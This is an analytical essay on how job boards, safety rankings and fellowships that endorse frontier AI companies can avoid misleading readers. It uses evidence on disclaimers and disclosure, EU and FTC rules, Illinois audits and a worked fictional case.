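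Regulators haven't always made the notice easy to see either. In December 2025, the FDA announced that it might stop requiring the notice on every panel of a label that makes such a claim. It told manufacturers it had "rarely, if ever," enforced the rule (FDA, 2025).

In a newer experiment on a more specific qualification, *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) showed American adults one of four labels for fish oil. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements don't prevent heart attacks, but 53.9% of people who saw a label with no health claim thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of one. The figure was 60.3% among people whose label said "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and, in smaller print on the back, that the research was not conclusive. The small print didn't cancel the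 effect of the claim, though it may have weakened it. The experiment can't show by how much, because nobody saw the front of the label without the back.

Qualifications can also have the opposite of their intended effect. The FDA tested several schemes for telling consumers how strong the evidence for a health claim was. In one scheme, adding a disclaimer to the better-supported claims for supplements made people rate the evidence more highly, perhaps because they took the disclaimer as a sign that an expert had looked into the claim. *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* cites earlier research suggesting that most American consumers took qualified health claims to be about the quality of the product instead of the strength of the evidence.

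Elizabeth, the commenter who doubted that OpenAI's safety jobs needed advertising, similarly predicted that no disclaimer could remove the implied approval while 80,000 Hours kept the job on its board. She thought a stern warning might make the job seem more valuable, because readers would wonder why else 80,000 Hours would list something so dangerous.

### Words that narrow a claim

The best evidence for qualifications is a 2009 survey of 3,777 people, which the FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2010) describes. Participants imagined a product (wrapping paper, a laundry basket or kitchen flooring) with a claim such as "green" or "green - made with recycled materials". They then said whether the claim suggested other benefits, such as being biodegradable or non-toxic.

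| Claim | Inferred a given unstated benefit, on average | Inferred no harm to the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Green" alone | 52% | 27% |
| "Green" with a specific reason | 30% | 16% |
| The specific reason alone | 23% | 10% |

Even a narrow and accurate claim produced a halo effect in about a quarter of people. The word "green" on its own raised that share by 29 percentage points, but adding a specific reason reduced the increase by 22 points.

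That result is much better than the one for the supplement notices, probably because the qualification was part of the claim. The questionnaire gave participants the whole phrase, so nobody could overlook the qualification. But 30% still inferred unstated benefits. If a note on the job board cut misreading by the same proportion and every visitor read it, misreading would fall below 10% only if fewer than about 17% of visitors would have inferred approval without the note.

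The FTC acknowledged that this research, which people often cite as evidence about environmental seals, didn't test any. The agency thought seals varied too much for testing one design to reveal much about the others, and assumed that consumers would read an unexplained seal the same way as the word "green". That is plausible, and the FTC has since warned that seals can mislead by "conveying more than a marketer intends," but it is still an assumption. Applying the result to a logo on a job board is also an assumption.

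One of the FTC's hypothetical examples closely resembles this dispute. A company displays the seal of the "U.S. EcoFriendly Building Association" because it is a member, although the association has never evaluated its products. The FTC advises the company to state that the seal refers only to membership. In another example, the certifier is called the "No Chlorine Products Association", so buyers can tell from the name what the certificate covers. A job board could similarly put the limits of what a listing means in the heading that readers see before they reach the vacancy.

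### When disclosure makes advice worse

A disclosed conflict of interest is even harder for readers to account for, because they have to guess how much it has distorted the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that people discount such advice too little and that disclosure can also make the advice worse.

Their experiment had 147 students estimate the value of coins in six jars. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" could examine it closely and suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, a line in large bold type told estimators that their adviser was paid for high guesses. Cain, in a dissertation also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports these averages:

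| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, and that change wasn't statistically significant. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the skepticism they expected, and partly because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

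The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the typical guess under disclosure was almost exactly right. People tended to underestimate the jars, and inflated advice pushed them toward the truth. Individual guesses were still further off with disclosure than without it because they varied more, but the jar result is a weak basis for a general rule about disclosure. Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four local houses, which participants judged more accurately. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected what people earned in much the same way as in the first experiment.

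The result has held up in a newer experiment. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

80,000 Hours isn't known to earn more when readers think well of Anthropic, so the finding on exaggerated advice applies poorly here. A milder version could still occur, because staff who believe a disclaimer has warned readers might feel freer to list a doubtful job. The experiments bear more directly on donors' investments in Anthropic. Readers who learn of such an investment still don't know whether to discount a favorable judgment slightly or disregard that judgment altogether.

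Specific warnings don't necessarily prevent misreading. In an unpublished test, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students read a vague warning that the suggestion might come from someone trying to influence them, while others read that the person wanted a high answer, or a low one. The suggestions strongly influenced students' answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. With only about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and warning, the test could have missed a modest benefit from specific warnings. Every student got a warning, so the test also can't show how they would have answered without one.

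### Two sections instead of one

Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the job board into two sections. One would list only jobs at organizations that 80,000 Hours is happy to endorse, where a recruit can do good simply by helping the organization succeed. The other would list any job that might do good, including safety jobs at companies 80,000 Hours has doubts about. Staff could be cautious about what they include in the first section and explain that leaving an organization out of it wasn't a criticism.

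If the board kept only the broader list, Cotton-Barratt thought the list should have a different name and website, though 80,000 Hours could still link to it prominently. Otherwise, he argued, 80,000 Hours was using up its own reputation on these employers. He added that a recruit who arrives trusting the employer's mission will have a very different experience from one who doesn't but thinks the job is worth taking anyway.

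Some experimental evidence supports having two sections. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found one remedy for people's failure to discount biased advice, which was to show it alongside unbiased advice and make the contrast explicit. Two sections on the same page would offer a similar contrast. Moving the second section to another website would remove the contrast but also the 80,000 Hours name, and no experiment shows which matters more. Either way, every card would need to show its section's heading, because someone who follows a link to a single vacancy doesn't see the page's layout.

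Cotton-Barratt also suggested finer grades, such as "fully endorsed" and "partially endorsed". These may not help, since the FDA found that disclaimers using only words to mark the strength of evidence for supplement claims had no consistent effect. Readers can probably distinguish two clearly different headings more easily than four similar ones.

The biggest drawback is that 80,000 Hours would have to judge organizations, which it says its listings don't do. A place in the first section would also be a far stronger endorsement than a listing is now, so a mistake there would do more harm. Staff would have to decide where to put Anthropic while depending heavily on a donor whose co-founder invested in the company. Putting Anthropic in the first section would invite suspicion of bias, while putting it in the second would be the job board's plainest criticism of the company so far.

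### Warnings about particular companies

Another option is to keep one list and say on each card what is wrong with the employer. Cotton-Barratt drafted a note that credited OpenAI's interest in safety but mentioned the broken promise to its safety teams and the exit agreements. Habryka thought the draft was too soft, although his own version, with the tobacco comparison, contained many of the same facts.

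A note like either of these gives readers information they can use, whereas "we do not necessarily endorse this employer" would be true of almost any employer. But warnings also affect opinions of the companies that don't get one. In the original example, the endorser lists 27 careful companies and 42 careless ones. Suppose it attaches a warning to half of the careless ones. A company without a warning then has a 27/48, or 0.56, chance of being careful. Readers who assume that the endorser warns them about every careless company will put that chance at 1, which is 0.44 too high and slightly worse than the original misreading. A critical note about OpenAI could therefore make readers think too well of Anthropic unless the job board wrote an equally candid one about Anthropic.

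The facts also have to be specific to each company. When Cotton-Barratt rewrote Habryka's opening paragraph, another commenter objected that the new version applied equally to Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt replied that he would keep the details about OpenAI further down, where fewer people would read them.

### Showing the grade and the weakest domain

Rankings need a different remedy, since the usual misreading is that the company in first place must be good. The Future of Life Institute could put grades before ranks and print each company's worst domain grade next to its average. Anthropic's entry would then read "C+ overall, D+ for existential safety", with its first place in smaller type. Like the phrases that worked best in the FTC's survey, this wording makes the qualification part of the claim. It also puts the weak grade where readers will see it, and visibility mattered a great deal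 with Morningstar's globes.

If a report card showed each company's worst domain grade, the 2026 grades would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Journalists would find it harder to turn those grades into "the safest AI company in the world". But Meta and Mistral would both show an F, so a customer choosing between them would still need the average. The choice of domains would also matter more, because splitting one into two would give every company another grade that could be an F. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers of a safety report card would draw different conclusions from this layout.

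### Whether this underestimates readers

Habryka objected to designing the board for people who misread it. He thought 80,000 Hours should recommend the jobs it judged best overall, including the complicated cases, rather than omit some because it disliked an association or feared that readers wouldn't follow its reasoning. On this view, simplifying the list would make it less honest.

Cotton-Barratt replied that even sophisticated readers can get the wrong idea, because some will browse for a minute and form an impression, as everyone does with most websites. He sympathized with the response that the board had explained its policy clearly, and thought people who misunderstood it were partly to blame. But he thought 80,000 Hours was partly to blame too, because the misunderstanding was predictable. Habryka agreed that a page should be accurate at a glance as well as on a close reading, and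 liked the idea of separate sections.

The label research supports Cotton-Barratt on this point. In the FTC's survey, people who cared about environmental issues answered much like those who didn't. More than half of the participants in the fish oil experiment had a college degree, well above the national share. Caring about AI risk and being well educated may therefore do little to stop someone from misreading a card. Prior knowledge of the product did make a difference. The labels had no significant effect on people who already took fish oil, but that was because many of them already believed in it.

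### An experiment on the job board

80,000 Hours could test how its readers interpret a listing. It would randomly assign each visitor who opens a safety or security job at a frontier AI company to one of four versions of the card, and show that visitor the same version on later visits.

| Version | What the visitor sees about OpenAI, for example |
| --- | --- |
| No note | The vacancy and the employer's name |
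| Generic note | "A listing is not an endorsement of the employer" |
| Specific warning | A short account of the superalignment team's resources and the exit agreements |
| Separate tier | The heading "Useful jobs at companies we do not endorse" |

A short survey would then ask visitors to say in their own words what 80,000 Hours thinks of the company. The direct question, whether 80,000 Hours approves of the company, would come second because it might suggest the idea of approval. Visitors would also estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the company would delay a profitable product for safety reasons, and say whether they remembered a note. The survey would also need a question to catch careless answers. Assadourian and colleagues asked about a supplement they had invented, and some people still said it would help to prevent cancer.

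To compare two versions, the number of answers needed for each is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who infer approval, *z*₁ depends on how strictly the study guards against false alarms and *z*₂ on how reliably it should detect a real difference. The largest sample is necessary when the shares are close to half, such as 55% and 45%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84, so

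*n* = 2.80² × 0.495 / 0.10² ≈ 388.

Assadourian and colleagues planned for the same number. But four versions make six possible pairs, and comparing each pair could produce a false result by chance. Dividing the 5% risk among the six comparisons raises *z*₁ to 2.64 and *n* to about 600 per version, or 2,400 answers in total.

That would also be enough to test Cotton-Barratt's threshold, provided the true share isn't too close to it. If 7% of visitors inferred approval, showing that the share was below 10% would take about 560 answers (with a one-sided test and the same 80% chance of success). If 9% did, it would take more than 5,000.

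This experiment counts visitors instead of vacancies, so the small number of frontier AI companies is less of an obstacle than in the test of whether listings bring in applicants. Measuring unearned legitimacy would require a fifth group, who would see the same vacancy on a plain page without the 80,000 Hours name, to show how much of a visitor's good opinion of Anthropic came from the board. People who agree to answer a survey probably read more carefully than those who don't, so the true rate of misreading would likely be higher than the measured rate. Finding out what journalists or legislative staff conclude would take a separate sample.

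80,000 Hours should also record how many visitors continue to the employer's application page. A specific warning might reduce false approval from 40% to 8% but also deter half the security specialists Barnes wants to send even to a reckless company. The board would then have to decide whether preventing those misreadings justified losing the applicants.

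## Rules for listing, removal, disclosure and use of an endorser's name

An endorser can commit in advance to rules for which companies it will list and when it will drop them, rather than relying on disclaimers. It can also set terms for companies that want to mention its endorsement. No endorser of AI companies appears to do all of this yet, but American and European rules on labels, ratings and advertising offer templates for much of it.

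### Published entry criteria

80,000 Hours publishes its general test for listing a job, but not its decisions about which teams to approve at each frontier AI company, which matter most in this dispute. Conor Barnes named a few of the approved OpenAI teams in a forum discussion that most users of the board would never see. Readers therefore have to guess how easily a careless company can get its jobs listed.

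The board could list the approved teams with a sentence of explanation for each. This would take little work, because staff have already made the decisions. But companies would also learn which words to use, and one could move ordinary engineers into a team with "alignment" in its name. Criteria that cost money to satisfy are harder to fake. After OpenAI broke its promise to its superalignment team, an obvious one is a yearly statement of how much computing power the safety team was promised and how much it received. A company could still lie, but it would have to put false figures in writing.

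The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) sets a higher standard for the certification schemes behind green and social labels. A scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and stakeholders about them, and have compliance monitored by a third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the companies using the label. The scheme must also be open on equal terms to any company willing and able to comply. Open access is fair to companies but would suit a job board badly. Open application left TRUSTe with a worse set of websites than the internet at large, and a board that chooses its own vacancies avoids this problem.

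### Removal triggers and a way back

In 2024 nobody outside 80,000 Hours could tell what OpenAI would have to do to lose its place on the organization's job board. An endorser that waits for a scandal to set its removal rule has to do so while friends, donors and critics press for particular answers. The company also can't know beforehand how the endorser would respond to a breach, so the threat of removal does little to prevent one.

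Triggers for a review could include a company breaking a published commitment, concealing a serious incident or punishing staff who raise concerns. For each trigger, the endorser would state the consequence and how soon it will decide. The Dow Jones index had an automatic review of this kind, and its operators announced Volkswagen's removal eleven days after the accusation.

An endorser should penalize concealment much more heavily than an open change of policy. If the penalties are the same, companies have more reason to quietly ignore a pledge than to announce a weaker one. Companies can also avoid triggers by making only vague promises, since nobody can show that a company has failed to apply "appropriate safeguards". An endorser that relies on triggers therefore needs to require a few measurable commitments before endorsing a company.

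A removed company also needs a way to return, or it has no reason to improve. The conditions for return should be as easy to check as the conditions for removal. For example, a company removed for using agreements to silence former employees could return after releasing them from those agreements, but "rebuilding trust" would be too vague a condition.

Triggers miss slow changes, such as a safety team that loses a few people every month, so the endorser also has to review each company on a schedule. Suppose it does so every *T* months, and a share *s* of breaches become public at once and lead to immediate action. If each review catches the rest, a breach goes uncorrected for an average of

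(1 − *s*)*T*/2 months.

If half of breaches are public, that is three months with yearly reviews and about three weeks with quarterly ones. A proper review of a company might take several days, whereas 80,000 Hours spends a minute on a familiar vacancy, but there are few frontier AI companies to review. TRUSTe promised yearly reviews and skipped more than a thousand of them, so each card should show the date of the last completed review. A company could hold back bad news until just after a review, which is a reason to vary the dates.

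### A minimum grade for a rank

The Future of Life Institute could publish grades for all the companies but rank only those with grades above a fixed minimum, so that coming first in a weak field doesn't make a company look better than it is.

If the 2026 index had ranked only companies with an overall grade of C or higher, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have kept their ranks, although Google DeepMind would have cleared the minimum by only 0.01. No company would have met a minimum of B-. No company would have met a rule requiring at least a C- in every domain either, because the best grade for existential safety was a D+. The domain rule fits the problem better because it stops a company from making up for a poor plan to control superhuman systems by publishing good documents about other things.

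Customers and marketing departments could still work out the order from the published grades, so the minimum would mostly change headlines unless the institute also limited how companies may describe their results. The institute would need to set the minimum before grading begins, because a reviewer may hesitate to give a grade that they know will decide whether a company gets a rank.

### Recusal and limits on funding

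The most detailed model for keeping raters independent is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which governs ESG raters. According to the law firm Matheson, in *ESG Ratings Regulation Latest Developments*, it has applied since 2 July 2026. Its main rules for the people who produce ratings are:

- They can't help rate a company if they own its shares, except through a diversified fund.
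- They can't help rate a company if they worked for it in the past year and this might cause a conflict of interest, or look like one.
- They can't take a senior management job at a company for nine months after helping to rate it.
- If an analyst leaves and joins a company they rated within a year, the rater has to recheck the analyst's last year of relevant work.

The institute could adopt these rules for its reviewers fairly easily. At 80,000 Hours, an employee who recently worked at Anthropic, or whose spouse works there, could leave decisions about the company to a colleague. But MATS couldn't exclude company employees without losing many of its mentors. It could let them choose and supervise fellows but keep them out of decisions about how MATS describes their employers.

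Donors are harder to deal with than staff. The European regulator can order an ESG rater to end a conflict of interest that comes from its owners, but charities don't have owners. One option is to cap the share of an endorser's money that comes from people with a stake in the companies it covers. If *k* is the cap and *F* is the endorser's other funding, it can accept at most

*kF*/(1 − *k*)

from those people. 80,000 Hours has received about £45 million, of which roughly £20 million came from Coefficient Giving. Treating all the Coefficient money as tied to Anthropic, a cap of 25% would have let the charity accept only £8.3 million of it, and cut its total funding by about a quarter. That is a high price for removing an influence that nobody has shown to exist.

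A donor could get around a cap by giving through another grantmaker, and a cap on past gifts doesn't stop the hope of future ones from influencing an endorser. An endorser should therefore also disclose donations it is seeking. METR refuses all donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, which is simpler and harder to evade, though METR still needs access to the companies' models.

### Terms for citing a result

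After an endorser publishes a safety grade, a company can quote only the favorable parts. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) address selective quotation using the example of a film critic. An excerpt from the critic's review becomes an endorsement when the film's producer puts it in an advertisement, though the review itself is not one. The advertisement is deceptive if the excerpt distorts the critic's opinion. The guides define a "product" to include a company, so the same reasoning covers an AI company that advertises its safety grade to customers.

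In another example, a building contractor praises a paint and the manufacturer then changes the formula. The manufacturer has to check that the contractor still holds that opinion before using the quotation again. AI companies change their products much more often than paint manufacturers do. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026 and Anthropic released new models in November, so an advertisement in December that cited the July grade might well need the same check.

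The institute could turn these principles into standard terms. A company that cites its result would have to give the overall grade, its lowest domain grade and the date, link to the full report, and stop citing the result when the next edition appears. The European rules already impose part of this on ESG raters, which have to attach a link to an explanation of their methods when they let a customer publish a rating.

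Such terms may have some legal force in the European Union. According to the European Union's directive, an older law already bans companies from claiming an endorsement they don't have or citing one in breach of its terms. That ban covers more than environmental claims. It is doubtful that a C+ counts as an endorsement, though, and a company may not need permission to say truthfully that it came first. The terms also couldn't apply to private lobbying, and there is little sign so far that the companies cite the index in public.

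### Checks on what companies claim

A job board could cheaply copy the random rechecks from the Gujarat experiment. It could randomly select some of the safety jobs it listed last year and ask the people who got them how they spend their time.

If a share *f* of a company's "safety" jobs are really something else, and the board checks *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

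If one job in five is mislabeled, the board has a 67% chance of finding at least one mislabeled job by checking five, and an 89% chance by checking ten. This assumes that new employees answer honestly, but some will have signed confidentiality agreements and others will be reluctant to criticize an employer they have just joined. The board could also ask former employees, and could stop listing a company's jobs if it refuses to let staff answer.

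Even honest answers wouldn't show whether the company's leaders listen to the safety team. Finding that out takes the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.

### Which endorsers the law covers

None of these laws requires much of a free job board or ranking published by a nonprofit.

| Law | Nonprofit's job board | Nonprofit's free ranking | AI company that advertises the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
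| EU directive on labels | No | No | Possibly, if AI safety counts as a "social characteristic" |
| EU regulation of ESG raters | No | No | No |
| FTC endorsement guides | Not unless it becomes part of a company's marketing | Not unless it becomes part of a company's marketing | Yes |

The directive has applied since 27 September 2026. It bans companies from displaying a sustainability label that isn't backed by a certification scheme or a public authority. A sustainability label is a voluntary mark that promotes a product or business by its environmental or social characteristics. The directive's examples of social characteristics include working conditions, human rights and animal welfare. It leaves open whether preventing an AI catastrophe also counts. Even if it does, the ban applies to the company displaying the label, so it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a job listing or a grade.

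Under the directive, companies may also no longer present something the law requires of every product in a category as a special feature of their own, and this ban could matter more. An AI company could break it by advertising a legally required safety measure to European consumers as proof of its good character, if its competitors had to take the same measure.

The regulation of ESG raters comes closer to covering the AI Safety Index, which scores companies partly on governance and social harm. But the regulation exempts nonprofits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, as long as they don't charge the companies or the readers. It only encourages these nonprofits to follow its transparency rules. A business that sold similar scores to European banks would probably need authorization. The regulation doesn't cover Gray Swan's tracker either, because the tracker rates AI models rather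 than organizations or financial products.

Even for the raters it covers, the regulation controls only the process. Regulators can make a rater publish its weights, but they may not interfere with a rating's content or method, so they can't make the rater measure pollution or safety better.

The FTC's guides cover advertising that consumers would take to reflect the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. They don't cover an independent listing that no company paid for or reused. If Anthropic advertised a listing or a grade, it would have to disclose any connection to the endorser that might affect how much weight people gave the endorsement, unless they would already expect that connection. The guides mention family relationships and early access to products, and both exist in AI safety. It is less clear whether the guides cover a donor who gives to the endorser and owns part of the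 company, or advertisements aimed at recruits. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of a broader law against deception, so the FTC would have to prove deception in each case.

The FTC's guides treat paid rankings more strictly. In their example, a website ranks headphones and accepts money for higher places. Disclosing the payments doesn't stop the ranking from being misleading, because the payments determine the order. The FTC also considers a ranking misleading if its method favors sellers because of their relationships with the website. This supports recusal over disclosure when a relationship with a company could change its grade.

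### Mandatory audits in Illinois

An AI company can ignore a job board's conditions more easily than a state law. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

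*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies can't opt out, which removes the adverse selection that spoiled TRUSTe's seal. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

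The audit still has some of the weaknesses of a voluntary certificate. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The company also redacts the report before publishing it, though it has to describe and justify the redactions. The Illinois audit rules don't give the auditor the right to dispute a redaction in public, as METR can.

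The more serious weakness is that each company writes the safety framework it has to follow. The law specifies which subjects the framework must cover but sets no limit on how much risk a company may take. A company that weakens a pledge only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor then checks compliance with the weaker version. ISO 14001 similarly lets each company set its own environmental targets.

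The law adds a penalty, which no endorser can impose. It bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Levi and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a misled job applicant couldn't use it to sue.

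Endorsers could use the audits as evidence, since a published report of a material breach would be a good trigger for removing a company. They should be careful about treating a clean report as a mark of approval, because it could mean only that the company kept some easy promises.

### The industry's own standards body

Frontier AI companies have also proposed checking one another. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led body to vet frontier models before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA is the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

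By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing creating their own standards body. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026) gives the body's planned name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

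Without a supervising agency, the new body would lack an important part of its model and would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more than the nuclear industry's institute, which had a regulator behind it. The companies know more than anyone else about testing their own models, and shared tests would make their results easier to compare. But to prove its worth, a body run by the companies would have to give failing results to its own founders.

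In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. She said evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find.

The new body could also give companies legitimacy they haven't earned. In one of the FTC's examples, an advertisement says that car parts are approved by the "American Institute of Science". If a parts manufacturer had set up the institute, the advertisement would be deceptive, because buyers would assume the institute was independent. A company that advertised approval from the "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" without saying who founded the authority would be taking a similar risk.

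### One company under these rules

Suppose that in 2028 a fictional American company called Meridale is the most transparent in the industry. It publishes its whistleblowing policy and answers every survey. In March it drops its promise to pause development at a dangerous threshold, and explains why. In May an intruder copies the weights of its best model. Nobody is hurt, but Meridale discloses the theft only five weeks later, when a journalist finds out.

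Meridale may have complied fully with the Illinois law. It published a justification for the weaker pledge. The law counts the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't apply. If Meridale had followed its own security practices, the auditor could report that the company complied.

An index like the Future of Life Institute's wouldn't lower Meridale's standing much either. Suppose its six domain grades were B, B-, B-, D, B+ and A-, with the D for existential safety, for an average of 2.73, a B-. If the pledge and the theft each lowered one domain grade by a full letter, the average would fall to 2.40, a C+, and Meridale could still come first.

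The rules described above would lead to these responses:

| Endorser | After the weaker pledge | After the concealed theft | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job board | Describes the change on every Meridale card within two weeks | Suspends all listings except security jobs | A public account of the theft, and an outside check of the repairs |
| Ranker | Lowers the grade for safety frameworks | Lowers the grade for current harms and adds a dated notice | A rank only when every domain reaches C- |
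| Fellowship | Tells applicants before they choose a mentor | Keeps current fellows but accepts no new Meridale mentors | The same public account, and a written promise that fellows can publish unfavorable results |

The ranker would show no rank for Meridale because of its D for existential safety. If Meridale advertised its result, it would have to write "C+ overall, D for existential safety".

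The job board would keep listing the security jobs because the theft makes them more useful. Barnes made this argument about OpenAI, and it applies even more strongly to a company whose weights have just been stolen. The fellowship would let current fellows finish, since they did nothing wrong and stopping their projects would mostly hurt them.

Meridale could fairly complain that a more secretive competitor could suffer the same theft, never admit it, and keep all its listings. Endorsers couldn't count on Illinois to reveal the theft, because the state exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymous totals. A job board could reduce this unfairness by requiring every listed company to promise to disclose thefts of model weights, so that a company that hid one would be breaking a specific promise.

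### What strict rules would cost

Strict rules make a listing more informative but exclude more of the careful companies. In the original example, a listed company had a 0.39 probability of being careful. Suppose new rules cut the share of careful companies listed from 90% to 50%, and the share of careless ones from 60% to 10%. That probability would rise to 0.68, but the rules would leave out 15 of the 30 careful companies instead of 3. Each would lose applicants who might have done good work there.

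Careless companies may need applicants for security jobs more than careful ones do. Until 80,000 Hours reports how often its listings change who gets hired, removing an advertisement for a useful security job means a definite loss for an uncertain improvement in what readers believe about the company.

Companies can also retaliate by withdrawing information. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index ignored the survey, and nothing obliges the others to keep answering. If OpenAI's admission about the timing of its outside testing lowers its grade more than not answering would have, the company would have good reason not to answer so frankly again. The institute could prevent this by never scoring a blank answer above the worst honest answer.

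That doesn't work for evaluators who need a company's cooperation. METR can't give Anthropic a low mark for a model it has never been allowed to examine, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to arrange another. An evaluator can at least agree with the company at the start that it will announce when access ends and whether it wanted to continue. The company could still end the arrangement, but it couldn't do so quietly while customers assumed the evaluations were continuing.
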